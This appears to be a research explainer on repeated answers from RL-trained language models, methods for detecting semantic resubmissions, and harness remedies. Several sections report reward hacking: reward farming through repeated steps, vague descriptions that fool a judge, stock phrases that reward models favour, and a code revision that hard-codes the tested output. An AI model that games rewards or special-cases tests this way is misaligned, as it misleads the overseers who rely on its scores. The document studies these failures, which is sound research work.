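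| Algorithm | Model size (parameters) | Effective answers before | Effective answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The share fell for every model tested. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more than half its variety, while the PPO model lost only about a tenth. A model that gave the same answer throughout a five-turn exchange would score 20%, so 15.4% implies longer exchanges or some replies without a readable answer.

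The table is evidence that the drop isn't limited to one algorithm. It doesn't show that PPO is safer than Dr. GRPO, because different teams trained the models and the models differ in size. All of the starting models come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, so the comparison provides little evidence about other families.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems, allowing one answer per problem. They then looked at questions that the model got wrong five times in a row, with a request to try again after each failure. In the paper's best-known result, all five answers were identical in nearly 70% of these cases.

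The 70% covers only questions the model never solved, which makes it higher than it would be for all questions. When the model changes its answer more often, it has a better chance of finding the right one, and the question then drops out of the count. Liu and colleagues report that the model solved 79.7% of its validation problems within five attempts. If that also holds for retries with "try again", the model was completely stuck on roughly one problem in seven.

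The figure also doesn't show why the answers were the same. If the history had no effect, the model would need to put about 93% of its probability on one wrong answer to give that answer five times in a row 70% of the time. Training may well have concentrated the distribution that much. But the earlier answers were in the context, so the model could have repeated them as often by copying, even with a less concentrated distribution. Sampling five answers to the same questions without the history would help separate these explanations.

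Two of the paper's examples illustrate this change in behaviour. Both use a puzzle in which each letter has a value from a repeating pattern, and the model has to find a missing value from the total for the word "numeric". Before reinforcement learning, the model tries several values and notices that the pattern repeats every eight letters, but it never finds the answer. After training on single answers, it matches the letters of the word to the start of the pattern without justification, derives a wrong value, and repeats the same derivation in the next four turns.

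The untrained model was no better at this puzzle than the trained model, but it gave several different wrong answers while the trained model repeated one. Variety helps only because it leaves some chance that a later attempt will succeed.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with small models. Larger and newer models can behave very differently, and two of them never repeated an answer exactly in the coding tests. Developers now devote a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, so this general kind of training doesn't have to make a model repeat itself. Those two models may also have been trained on tasks with several turns, as Liu and colleagues' remedy requires.

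### Whether reinforcement learning always lowers entropy

Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Cui and colleagues and by Yue and colleagues, for the claim that reinforcement learning leaves models with low entropy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that Yue and colleagues found trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts increased. One would expect this if training made good answers more likely without adding new ones, and reduced the variety that helps when there are many attempts.

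Agents that act over several turns show a similar narrowing. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that takes images as input to play puzzles, find objects and control a simulated robot arm. Entropy fell steadily during training, and the agents went from describing what they saw in varied ways to using short templates. As variety fell, the model's overall score rose from 0.21 to 0.82 out of 1.

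Clay and colleagues show that entropy can also rise. They trained models with rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, regardless of the answer. With 10,000 varied prompts, the entropy of OLMo 3 rose, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed after about 400 steps. With only 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while the other abilities were mostly unharmed.

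Their explanation is that answers the model already gives a high probability are sampled more often and so receive more of the random rewards. With few prompts, this repetition makes those answers even more likely, while with many prompts the rewards reinforce all kinds of behaviour and spread the probability out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also kept low entropy on a narrow set of prompts, but its mathematics scores improved, presumably because its most likely answers were more often right.

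These experiments are good evidence that the range of prompts matters, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the reward does depend on whether the answer is right. They also show a model becoming more certain and less accurate at the same time, which is the combination most likely to produce repeated wrong answers.

Clay and colleagues also dispute the view that reinforcement learning can only select from what the base model already does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Before training, the model solved it in 3.9% of samples. Training with a reward for only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%, and training with a denser reward, which gave partial credit for five steps of the solution, raised it to 92.2%. The researchers conclude that the limit comes from sparse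 rewards, and report that the trained model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference solution.

The result doesn't contradict the Pass@K argument as clearly as the researchers suggest. A model that solves a problem 3.9% of the time has a Pass@128 above 99%, so the base model could already find the right answer with repeated sampling. A version that the researchers had first trained to avoid the right answer started at 0% and stayed there under both rewards. The model learned far more from rare successes and partial successes with the dense reward, but the experiment doesn't show a model learning to give a final answer it never gave before.

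After this training, the model gave one answer at least 92% of the time. Such a narrow distribution is harmless here because the answer is right. Entropy loss hurts retries only on questions where the model has converged on a wrong answer, and the average entropy over all questions can't show how many of those there are.

### Partial credit for repeated steps

In the cases so far, repetition was a side effect of rewarding right answers, but a badly designed reward can also reinforce repetition directly.

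Partial credit can reward repetition. In Clay and colleagues' AIME experiment, a language model acted as judge and checked each solution for five steps, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. If a scoring rule gave credit for a step every time it appeared, a model could write the first step twelve times and score 0.60, the same as for completing all five. The researchers write that models often try to "farm" rewards in this way, so they told the judge to flag circular reasoning and took off 0.3 if the solution looped without reaching the right answer.

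This was a precaution, and they don't report how often it was needed. Their rule already removed any benefit from the exploit, since it counted each step as either present or absent and gave no extra reward for a second copy.

The same experiment gave partial credit for some wrong answers. The right answer was 117, and the answer 118, which comes from forgetting to remove a pair counted twice, earned 0.6. The model that had learned to avoid the right answer never gave it, but its average reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most that any wrong answer could earn, so the model must have earned close to that on nearly every attempt. Always answering 118 would produce this score. The published average doesn't show whether the model did so, but if it did, a reward of this kind would do little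 to change that.

When a model gets several attempts per problem, partial credit could directly reward resubmitting the same answer. For example, a coding exercise might give a reward after each attempt equal to the share of tests passed, and end when all the tests pass. A program that passes eight out of ten tests would earn 0.8 per attempt, so submitting it five times would earn 4.0, while solving the problem on the first attempt would earn 1.0. Rewarding only improvement over the best earlier attempt would remove this incentive.

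### Generic descriptions that satisfy a judge

Wang and colleagues did observe agents using reusable text to exploit a reward. At each turn, their agents had to describe the current state of the environment and predict the next one. In Sokoban, for example, they had to say where the player, boxes and targets were. A language model either compared the descriptions with the true positions itself or extracted the details for a program to check. The agent earned up to 0.5 for the description and up to 0.5 for the prediction, on top of its reward for completing the task.

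In some settings, the agents learned to write generic descriptions that fitted many states and satisfied the judge. Because the reward came at every turn, a vague description that passed once could pass again at the next turn, even if the agent had not understood the new state. The exploit was most noticeable when the training method also assigned credit turn by turn, which Wang and colleagues see as a sign of how effectively that method maximises reward.

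An agent can exploit the reward for descriptions by leaving out the details that would make its description wrong. The evidence for this behaviour comes from case studies, and no rate is given. It differs from the general drift towards templates, which occurred with and without the reward, because an agent can use the same sentence pattern at every turn and still fill in the correct positions.

The equivalent in a retry would be a sentence such as "I misread the question and have now corrected the error", which fits almost any failed attempt and could satisfy a judge that didn't check the new answer.

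### Stock phrases favoured by reward models

The best measurements of repetition under a learned reward come from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks whose answers a program can't check. In one, the model replied to patients as a counsellor, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the replies. In the other, it wrote short stories, which were scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences.

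Over 200 training steps, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost all stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. These exploits appeared on prompts outside the training data, so the model had learned general habits.

The scores from the reward models kept rising while the quality of the text fell. On MindEval, a separate benchmark for mental health conversations, the counselling model peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37. The story-writing model fell from 58.9 to 54.8 on its benchmark. The counselling model's largest drop, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 near the end, was in a category that covers using natural language and avoiding repeated phrases and formulas.

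Repetition also spread to text that the reward models didn't score. The model reasoned privately before writing a story, and the share of this reasoning that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Training on the reply can change the reasoning too, because the reasoning influences the reply.

Baldo and colleagues also let the counsellor write up to four replies to a simulated patient, with the reward model scoring each one in light of those before it. This context could make repetition easier to detect, since opening with "Okay" looks fine in a single reply but odd in the fourth reply in a row. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and some of the same habits returned, such as asking several questions at once.

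They also tried to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the training runs and added them to the roughly 30,000 original examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply avoided the known habits and the rejected one showed at least one of them. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When they trained the counsellor against it, quality declined in the same way, but the habits they found were mostly different.

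These figures show how a preference reward can spread a phrase through most of a model's replies, regardless of context. They don't measure how often a model resubmits an answer, since a model that opens every reply with "Okay" can still change its answer. An apology could spread in the same way if reward models scored it highly, but Baldo and colleagues didn't test replies to corrections.

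## Detecting a repeated answer when the wording has changed

Comparing text character by character finds only the most literal resubmissions. Suppose a task asks for a Python function that adds the whole numbers from 1 up to and including n, and a model's first attempt leaves out n. Here are that attempt and two possible revisions:

```python
# Failed attempt
def add_up(n):
    return sum(range(n))

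# Revision A
def add_up(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(n):
        total += k
    return total

# Revision B
def add_up(n):
    return sum(range(n+1))
```

In Python, range(n) counts from 0 to n − 1, so for n = 3 the failed attempt returns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 when it should return 6. Revision A uses a loop and new variable names but still returns 3. Revision B adds two characters and returns 6. A is therefore a semantic repeat and B is correct, although B looks much more like the failed attempt.

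The table shows how the main comparison methods would classify the two revisions. The correct result is "repeat" for A and "new" for B.

| Method | Revision A | Revision B | What one comparison takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | New | New | Two strings |
| Edit distance | New | Repeat | Two strings |
| Syntax trees | New | New | A parser |
| Final answers | Nothing to extract | Nothing to extract | A rule for finding the answer |
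| Embeddings | Probably new | Probably a repeat | One embedding per answer |
| Two-way entailment | Repeat, if the descriptions are accurate | New, if the descriptions are accurate | A description of each program and two checks |
| Running both on n = 3 | Repeat | New | A safe place to run code |
| Language model as judge | Depends on the question | New, if the judge notices the +1 | One model call |

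### Text and syntax

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Revision B is two insertions away from the failed attempt. Revision A is at least 48 edits away, because it is 48 characters longer. Any cut-off high enough to count A as a repeat would also count B as one, so no cut-off classifies both revisions correctly.

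Exact matching errs only by missing reworded repeats, but it may miss a great many. Some evidence comes from evolutionary program search, in which a language model alters earlier programs, a scorer rates the results, and the better ones become the starting point for further changes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that rerunning the same prompt almost never reproduced the original program byte for byte, yet the new program typically recovered a substantial part of the original's score. The new programs may include both rewordings of the old solution and different solutions that scored nearly as well, and neither the text nor the score is enough to tell them apart.

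A parser can remove some of the surface differences by converting a program into an abstract syntax tree, which records the operations and how they nest but not the spacing. *GraphAHA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) strips out comments and built-in descriptions, builds the tree and reduces it to a short value called a hash. Checking for a repeat then takes a single lookup, however many programs came before.

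They also used these hashes to count repeats in an earlier search method, AB-MCTS, which at each step either writes a new program or tries to repair an existing one using its test results. They ran it with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which are small and now old models, at a temperature of 1. Repairs that returned the original program made up between 5.2% and 11.8% of everything the method generated, depending on the model and benchmark. The rate among repairs alone must be higher, because these totals include the new programs.

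Different reasoning can also lead to the same program. In one run, DeepSeek-Coder wrote the same program eight times from five different written plans. Li and colleagues chose this run for its heavy duplication.

Comparing syntax trees doesn't help with revision A, because a loop and a call to sum produce different trees even if every variable has a standard name. The method therefore misses such rewrites, but when it reports a match, the two programs do the same thing.

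That guarantee disappears if the program doing the comparison removes too much detail. *EvoPINN* (2026) describes a search for algorithms that train neural networks to satisfy physical equations. Its filter compares each new program with its parent twice, once using ordinary syntax trees and once using trees in which standard placeholders replace the variable names and constants. A new program must differ from its parent in both comparisons, so the filter rejects any revision that only changes a constant.

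Ignoring constants makes sense in a search for new mechanisms, but it would be a poor way to detect resubmissions, since a wrong constant is a common bug. If the failed attempt had used range(n+2), it would have returned 10 for n = 3. Changing the 2 to a 1 would fix it, but the filter would classify the corrected code as a repeat.

*Mutation Without Variation* (2026), which studies programs that steer an agent around a grid, also compares them at two levels. The full tree keeps every detail. A "skeleton" tree replaces each specific action or direction with its category, so two programs that differ only in a direction have the same skeleton. The skeleton can show whether a search has settled on one overall design, but for a retry it would again hide small fixes.

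### Final answers

For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a program can detect a repeat by comparing only the final answers, however the reasoning is worded, which takes almost no computation. It finds each answer by a rule, such as taking the number in a marked box, and converts it to a standard form so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

Most errors come from the rule that extracts the answer. In the date question, the model first answered 28 days and then replied that 1 April falls exactly four weeks after 3 March. A rule that takes the last number in the reply would extract 3 and count the reply as a new answer. A better rule that found "four weeks" would still have to convert it into days to detect the repeat.

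A program has no final answer in this sense. The explanation that comes with it might contain one, such as a claim that add_up(3) now returns 6, but a model could make that claim about revision A as easily as about revision B.

### Embeddings and thresholds

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

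cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1. A harness can store one vector for each attempt and flag any retry whose similarity to an earlier attempt exceeds a threshold.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used an embedding similarity threshold of 0.95 in an evolutionary program search. When a proposed program's similarity to an earlier one exceeded the threshold, a language model judged whether the new program was meaningfully different. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, the paper reports that the embedding filter improved the search substantially and that the judge added little.

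The judge can correct only one of the two possible errors, because it checks only revisions that are similar enough to the failed attempt. Revision B probably is, so the judge may detect the +1. Revision A may well fall below the similarity threshold, in which case the system accepts it as new without sending it to the judge.

A fixed similarity threshold also works differently on different tasks. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) measured the diversity of the answers in a run as 1 minus their average cosine similarity. For programs that schedule computing jobs before a deadline, diversity averaged 0.02 with the basic harnesses, so the average similarity between two programs was 0.98. For instructions that help a model solve school mathematics problems, diversity was 0.60, so the average similarity was 0.40. A threshold of 0.95 would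 therefore treat an average pair of scheduling programs as duplicates, but not an average pair of instructions. Part of the difference may come from the embedding models, since the researchers used one for code and another for text.

They also tested the kind of filter used in ShinkaEvolve on 12 simple harnesses and five tasks. They tried thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, each with and without a judge, and also a filter that rejected only exact duplicates. On four of the five tasks, the answers became slightly more varied on average, but the best results did not consistently improve. In circle packing, where a higher score is better, the average best score was 2.44 without a filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one. For the shortest route through 100 cities, the average best length was 1,719 without a filter and between 1,721 and 1,777 with one. The clearest gain was on the scheduling task, where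 a threshold of 0.8 improved the result from −91.94 to −91.68, but this gain was much smaller than the spread between harnesses.

These results weaken the case for such filters as a general way to improve a search, although the two studies used different models and harnesses. They provide little evidence about whether the filters identify repeats correctly, because both studies evaluated a filter by the best program the search found. A search can fail to improve even if every program the filter rejects is a true duplicate.

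The embedding measure was more informative about the searches themselves. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that when each prompt included earlier answers, the new answers became more alike as the run went on and were less varied than answers from running one unchanged prompt repeatedly. They suggest that the earlier answers cause this narrowing, which would fit the evidence on copying. The models included Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, both much larger than those in Gumaan's experiments.

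A filter also has to check new answers against discarded ones. The filters in both studies compare a new program only with those currently in the population, so they can treat a program that the search has already discarded as new. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* recommends filters that take deletions into account, because searches tend to redo discarded work. A harness that shortens its transcript has the same problem if it checks retries only against the attempts still in the context.

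### Two-way entailment

Two statements mean the same thing if each follows from the other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*. They used a language model to check pairs of sampled answers in both directions, and grouped together answers that passed both checks. They then calculated semantic entropy, the measure of confidence described earlier, from these groups.

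A check for repeated answers should test entailment in both directions. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not vice versa. If a model changes its answer from the first to the second after a correction, testing only whether the old answer entails the new one would count the vaguer answer as a repeat.

Each pair of answers needs two checks, so comparing a retry with four earlier attempts takes up to eight checks, and grouping ten answers, which form 45 pairs, could take 90. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) used a different test of sameness and a grouping method that needs fewer comparisons. It compared each new text with one random member of each existing group and added the text to the first group that matched. The result can depend on the order of the texts, because a model may match the first text with the second and the second with the third,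 but not the first with the third.

Entailment applies to statements, so using it on code requires a description of what each program does. "Adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1" describes both the failed attempt and revision A, while "adds the numbers from 0 to n" describes revision B. With these descriptions, the method correctly classifies revision A as a repeat and revision B as a new answer. But a model that wrote revision A as a fix might also describe it as including n. The method would then classify revision A as new, because it compares only the descriptions and doesn't check them against the code.

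### Running both programs

The most direct test for code is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. For n = 3, the failed attempt and revision A both return 3, while revision B returns 6. The programs need to run in an isolated environment, because generated code can do damage, and with a time limit, because they can run forever. Li and colleagues set the limit at six seconds in the GraphAHA experiments.

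The test's result depends on which inputs it uses. For n = 0, all three programs return 0, so a test on that input alone would wrongly count revision B as a repeat. The inputs should include the one the earlier attempt failed on. A revision that fixes that failure must give a different output there, so the test won't count it as a repeat.

The test should compare outputs rather than scores. Two programs can each pass eight tests out of ten but fail different ones.

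Even if two programs agree on every input tested, they may differ on another. If they differ on a share d of all possible inputs, the chance that k random inputs miss the difference is:

P(no difference found) = (1 − d)^k

If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests miss the difference 37% of the time and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time. More tests reduce this risk but can't remove it when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

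In the GraphAHA experiments on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the method with Qwen2.5-Coder passed the visible tests on 63.2% of problems but the full set of tests on only 27.1%. So more than half of the programs that passed every visible test were wrong on some other input.

Comparing programs by running them can also produce false differences. If a task specifies that n is positive, two correct programs may still differ for n = −1, where one might return 0 and the other stop with an error. Random numbers, rounding and the order of items in a list can cause the same problem. The comparison should use only inputs that the task allows and ignore differences in output that the task permits.

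### Language models as judges

A language model can compare answers of any kind, including those that have no fixed format and can't be run as code. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives an example of instructions for this comparison. The model receives the original prompt and two responses, reasons briefly, and then decides whether reading the second response would give the reader substantially new or different information.

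A judge's verdict can depend on how the question is worded. Revision A does nothing that the failed attempt didn't do, so it gives a user no new answer. But a judge asked whether the two programs are "meaningfully different" could reasonably say yes, because one uses a loop. A better question for detecting resubmissions is whether the two programs return the same outputs on all permitted inputs.

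A judge usually costs more than the other methods because every comparison needs a model call, and long answers make each call more expensive. Judges can also give too much weight to style, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with long revisions.

Training a small classifier to detect repeated answers can reduce the computation needed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* describes one for mathematics solutions that reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out examples. The labels may have come from a language model, so the classifier may agree with people at a different rate.

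### How often the methods agree with people

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues counted two replies as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names counted as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of replies themselves, trained a small language model called DeBERTa on 1,000 of them, and used the other 100 to test it against human judgement.

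The trained model agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs. An appendix gives the figure as 71%, but 79% is probably right. The paper reports the same F1 score, 0.811, alongside both figures, and F1 depends on the number of errors:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + errors)

TP is the number of pairs that both the model and the people placed in the class being scored. With 21 errors in 100 pairs, a TP of 45 gives 0.811, but with 29 errors no whole-number value of TP gives that score.

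Because the sample had only 100 pairs, the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 70% to 86%. Still, DeBERTa did better than every alternative tested, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases; BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words; and versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini trained on the same labels.

An error rate of about 20% is a serious problem when repeats are rare. Suppose 10% of retries are repeats, and a classifier mislabels 20% of the repeats and 20% of the new answers. It will label 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of retries as repeats, and more than two thirds of those will actually be new answers.

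Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to count how many different answers each of 20 models gave in ten replies to the same open-ended prompt, at a temperature of 1. The averages ranged from 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.7 for Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, GPT-4o gave five differently worded replies to a question about the best car to buy in 2023. All five recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, but exact matching would have counted them as five different answers.

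The variety increased sharply when the researchers kept the earlier replies in the context and asked for a different answer each time. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. So earlier answers in the context don't always lead to repetition. But these prompts had many acceptable answers, whereas a model that has failed a test may have to find the only right one.

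The 79% is also a weak guide to how well a classifier would detect resubmissions. The replies answered requests for stories, opinions, facts and random choices, and the researchers excluded requests for code when they selected prompts from real conversations. None of the pairs matched a failed answer with a revision written after feedback, so a classifier's accuracy on corrections would need to be measured separately.

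### Whether the revision repaired the fault

After feedback, it often matters more whether the revision repaired the criticised fault than whether it gives the same answer. A revision can be new without being a repair. Suppose the feedback shows that add_up(3) should return 6, and the model writes this:

```python
# Revision C
def add_up(n):
    return 6 if n == 3 else sum(range(n))
```

Running this program on n = 3 gives a new, correct answer, but for every other positive n, the function still leaves out n. The model has changed the output that the feedback mentioned without fixing the fault that caused it. Testing n = 4 or n = 5 would reveal the fault.

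A revision can correct the criticised mistake and still give the same answer. In the date question, a model might calculate 30 − 3 + 1 = 28, using 30 days for March. After the user points out that March has 31, it might calculate 31 − 3 = 28, now leaving out 1 April by mistake. This is still a resubmission for the user, who gets the same wrong answer, but for someone trying to improve the model it is a different problem from ignored feedback.

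Yen and colleagues collected labels about repairs for 842 retries and required quotations as evidence. A program can check whether these quotations appear in the revised answers, and all 2,029 non-empty quotations did, word for word. This check can catch invented evidence, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the label.

### New reasoning, long documents and correct answers

Whether new reasoning that leads to the same final answer should count as a repeat depends on the purpose of the comparison. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to learn several ways of solving mathematics problems. They measured a solution's novelty as 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any earlier solution, and counted it only when the final answer was correct. Correct solutions to a problem normally have the same final answer, so comparing final answers would have treated every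 correct solution after the first as a repeat. When the answer is wrong, the final answer usually matters more than the reasoning, because a new derivation of the same wrong answer does not help the user.

The final answer can also be right while the reasoning is wrong. If a teacher accepts a student's number but rejects the proof, a retry with the same number and a valid proof fully corrects the mistake. In such cases, the comparison should cover the proof.

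Overall similarity is almost useless for detecting a repeated answer in a long document. Suppose a model drafts a contract of 100 clauses and is told to change the notice period from 30 days to 60. Changing only that number fixes the error but leaves the contract nearly identical to the failed version, while rewording the other 99 clauses and keeping the 30 days makes it look new without fixing the error.

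An embedding may change very little when a few clauses of a document are replaced. Suppose a document's vector is the sum of 100 clause vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Replacing k clauses with unrelated ones would give a cosine similarity of (100 − k) / 100 between the old and new versions, so replacing five would lower it only to 0.95. Real embeddings don't follow this simplified model exactly, and many embedding models ignore text beyond a certain length, so a change near the end might not affect the embedding at all.

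Here too, it is better to compare only the part the feedback concerns. Lange and colleagues do something similar by embedding only the parts of a program that the model is allowed to change, so that fixed code doesn't raise the similarity. The relevant part can be harder to find in prose, because a clause may have moved or the feedback may be about something missing, such as a refusal the reply should have contained. A judge then needs the feedback as well as both versions of the document.

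None of these methods can show whether a model was right to keep its answer. If revision B had been the first attempt, a user had wrongly objected, and the model had submitted it again, every method would correctly report that the answer was unchanged, even though the model was right to keep it. A harness should therefore record an answer as failed only after a reliable check, such as a test that matches the task. After an objection without such a check, it can record only that the answer did not change. Zhang and colleagues point out that on questions of taste, users may even prefer the same recommendation each time.

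### A procedure that starts with cheap checks

The order below saves the expensive comparisons for cases that the cheap ones can't settle.

1. Decide which part of the reply counts as the answer. Keep a record of every failed attempt outside the model's context, so that shortening the transcript doesn't erase it.
2. Convert the retry to a canonical form and look it up among the failed attempts. For code, remove comments and formatting but keep the constants. A match means a repeat, while a mismatch settles nothing.
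3. If the task has a short final answer, extract it and compare its standard form with the earlier answers. If the program can't find an answer, treat the result as unknown and not as new.
4. For code, run the retry on the input that failed before, then on other permitted inputs, including very small and very large ones. A relevant difference from every failed attempt means that the answer is new. Agreement with one of them on all the inputs means a probable repeat.
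5. For longer text, use embeddings to find the most similar earlier attempts, but don't let a threshold decide the result. Then apply two-way entailment or a judge to the passages that the feedback concerns.
6. Check separately whether the revision repaired the fault. Use new test inputs for code, and for text use a judge that has to quote its evidence.
7. Before relying on the results, have people label a sample of pairs from the same kind of task, and count false repeats and missed repeats separately. False repeats matter more if the harness will block a retry automatically, because it could block a correct answer.

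In the add_up example, step 2 finds no match for either revision. Step 4 runs both revisions on n = 3 and A on a few more inputs, then identifies A as a probable repeat and B as new. Step 4 does this without calling a language model.

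## Preventing resubmission at run time

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what happens after a failed attempt. The harness can add an instruction, record the failure differently, sample the next answer differently, or end the run.

### Six harnesses on the same tasks

Gumaan tested such remedies in the simulated office, this time letting the model choose its own calls. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, used greedy decoding and had up to six steps for each of 24 tasks. A task counted as solved only if the office ended up in the required state, for example with the right text in the right file.

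| Harness | Exact repeats among failed actions | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Standard transcript with a "do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description in place of the failed call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Standard transcript with a decoder ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and decoder ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| No record of the failure | 80% | 67% | 33% |

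A run counted as ending in a loop if it used all six steps and repeated an action. Each task accounts for about four percentage points, so the last column ranges only from 8 to 14 tasks. The differences in repetition are larger, but they also come from a single very small model.

### Instructions not to repeat

Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on how often it repeated them. In a task-by-task comparison, the 95% interval for the change in repetition ran from a 44-point decrease to a 12-point increase. This fits Gumaan's probability measurements, in which the same instruction hardly changed how likely the model was to write the failed call.

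The instruction did seem to help the model finish its tasks, as it solved 14 instead of 10, an increase of 17 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 33). That interval would be expected if four tasks changed from failure to success and none changed the other way. If the instruction had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so the gain may not be real. The model also wrote less, 47 tokens per run instead of 67. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

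Larger models can ignore such instructions too. In the coding tests by Yen and colleagues, every retry prompt told the model to review its earlier attempts and provide an improved answer, yet Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted an identical program in 48% of its retries. The instruction may still have reduced the rate, because the researchers didn't test retries without it.

The position of an instruction may also matter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites early experiments with coding agents in which reminders worked better in the user role than in the system role, which is normally used for standing instructions. Gumaan's instruction was in the system prompt, so a reminder placed right after the failure might have worked better.

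### Replacing or deleting the failed call

Replacing the failed call with a description removes the text that the model would copy. The harness writes something like "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted", using the error information it already has. This roughly halved exact repeats, although the interval for the difference just includes zero.

Even with the description, the model can reach the same call again by the same reasoning, because the goal and the list of tools are still in the context. When Gumaan combined the description with a decoder ban, the ban still took effect about half as often as it did with the standard transcript. A description can also omit something the model needs. If one character in a file path is wrong, the model may have to see the path to find the mistake.

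Deleting the failed step gave by far the worst result. It restores the exact context that led to the failure, so a model using greedy decoding writes the same call until it runs out of steps. If one step succeeds and the next five fail identically, four of the five failures are repeats, or 80%. The measured rate is therefore about as high as a six-step limit allows.

Yang nevertheless recommends clearing the context before every retry and calls this "always beneficial". The recommendation follows from the context-contamination model described earlier, but that model assumes each clean restart is a fresh random draw, which is not true with greedy decoding.

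Yang estimates that clean restarts would solve 21% more tasks within three attempts. This estimate is based on one company's published success rates for one attempt and for three. Yang calculated the model's only unknown success rate from those same figures, so the model's close fit to them does not test the theory.

Yang also gives results for two coding agents that did start afresh on each attempt. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five. If each attempt had independently had the same 33.2% chance of success on every task, it would have solved 86.7% within five. The corresponding figures for OpenHands were 26.8%, 44.1% and 79.0%. Yang attributes the gap to some tasks being harder than others, which would also make clean restarts less valuable than the 21% suggests.

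A clean restart makes the most sense when the feedback contains little information and the temperature is high enough for the next attempt to differ. At a temperature of 0, the prompt also has to change.

### Summarising earlier attempts

Summarizing the earlier attempts is a compromise between keeping the whole history and deleting it. Yen and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task, one with the full history and one with the earlier attempts replaced by a summary.

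| Benchmark | Pairs of runs | Change in success with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 360 | −14.4 points |
| ResearchRubrics (research reports) | 180 | −7.2 points |
| CLBench DKR (domain knowledge) | 180 | −6.1 points |
| AdvancedIF (complicated instructions) | 200 | −0.5 points |
| HumanEval Pro (code) | 800 | +0.5 points |
| MBPP Pro (code) | 800 | +1.8 points |

The losses on HealthBench seem to conflict with the case for removing failed text. One possible explanation is that a failed HealthBench answer contains more worth keeping than a failed Python function or tool call. The answer can meet most of its grading criteria and still fail. If a summary drops the passages that met them, the model has to write those passages again and may do it worse. A short Python function is easier to rewrite from the task description, and a tool call is easier still.

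AdvancedIF fits this explanation less well, because summaries barely lowered performance there even though its answers also have to meet several requirements. The experiments differ in other ways too. The coding runs used a temperature of 0 and the others 0.7, and the HealthBench result comes from only two models and 60 tasks. Yen and colleagues also measured success, not repetition. Their summaries may have reduced repeats in coding without helping the models solve more tasks, as happened with Gumaan's descriptions.

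Researchers could settle this by testing the same models with a full history, a summary or only a description of the failure, on both long and short answers, and counting repeats as well as successes. Until then, it seems sensible to remove the text of a failed tool call but keep a long answer that was mostly right.

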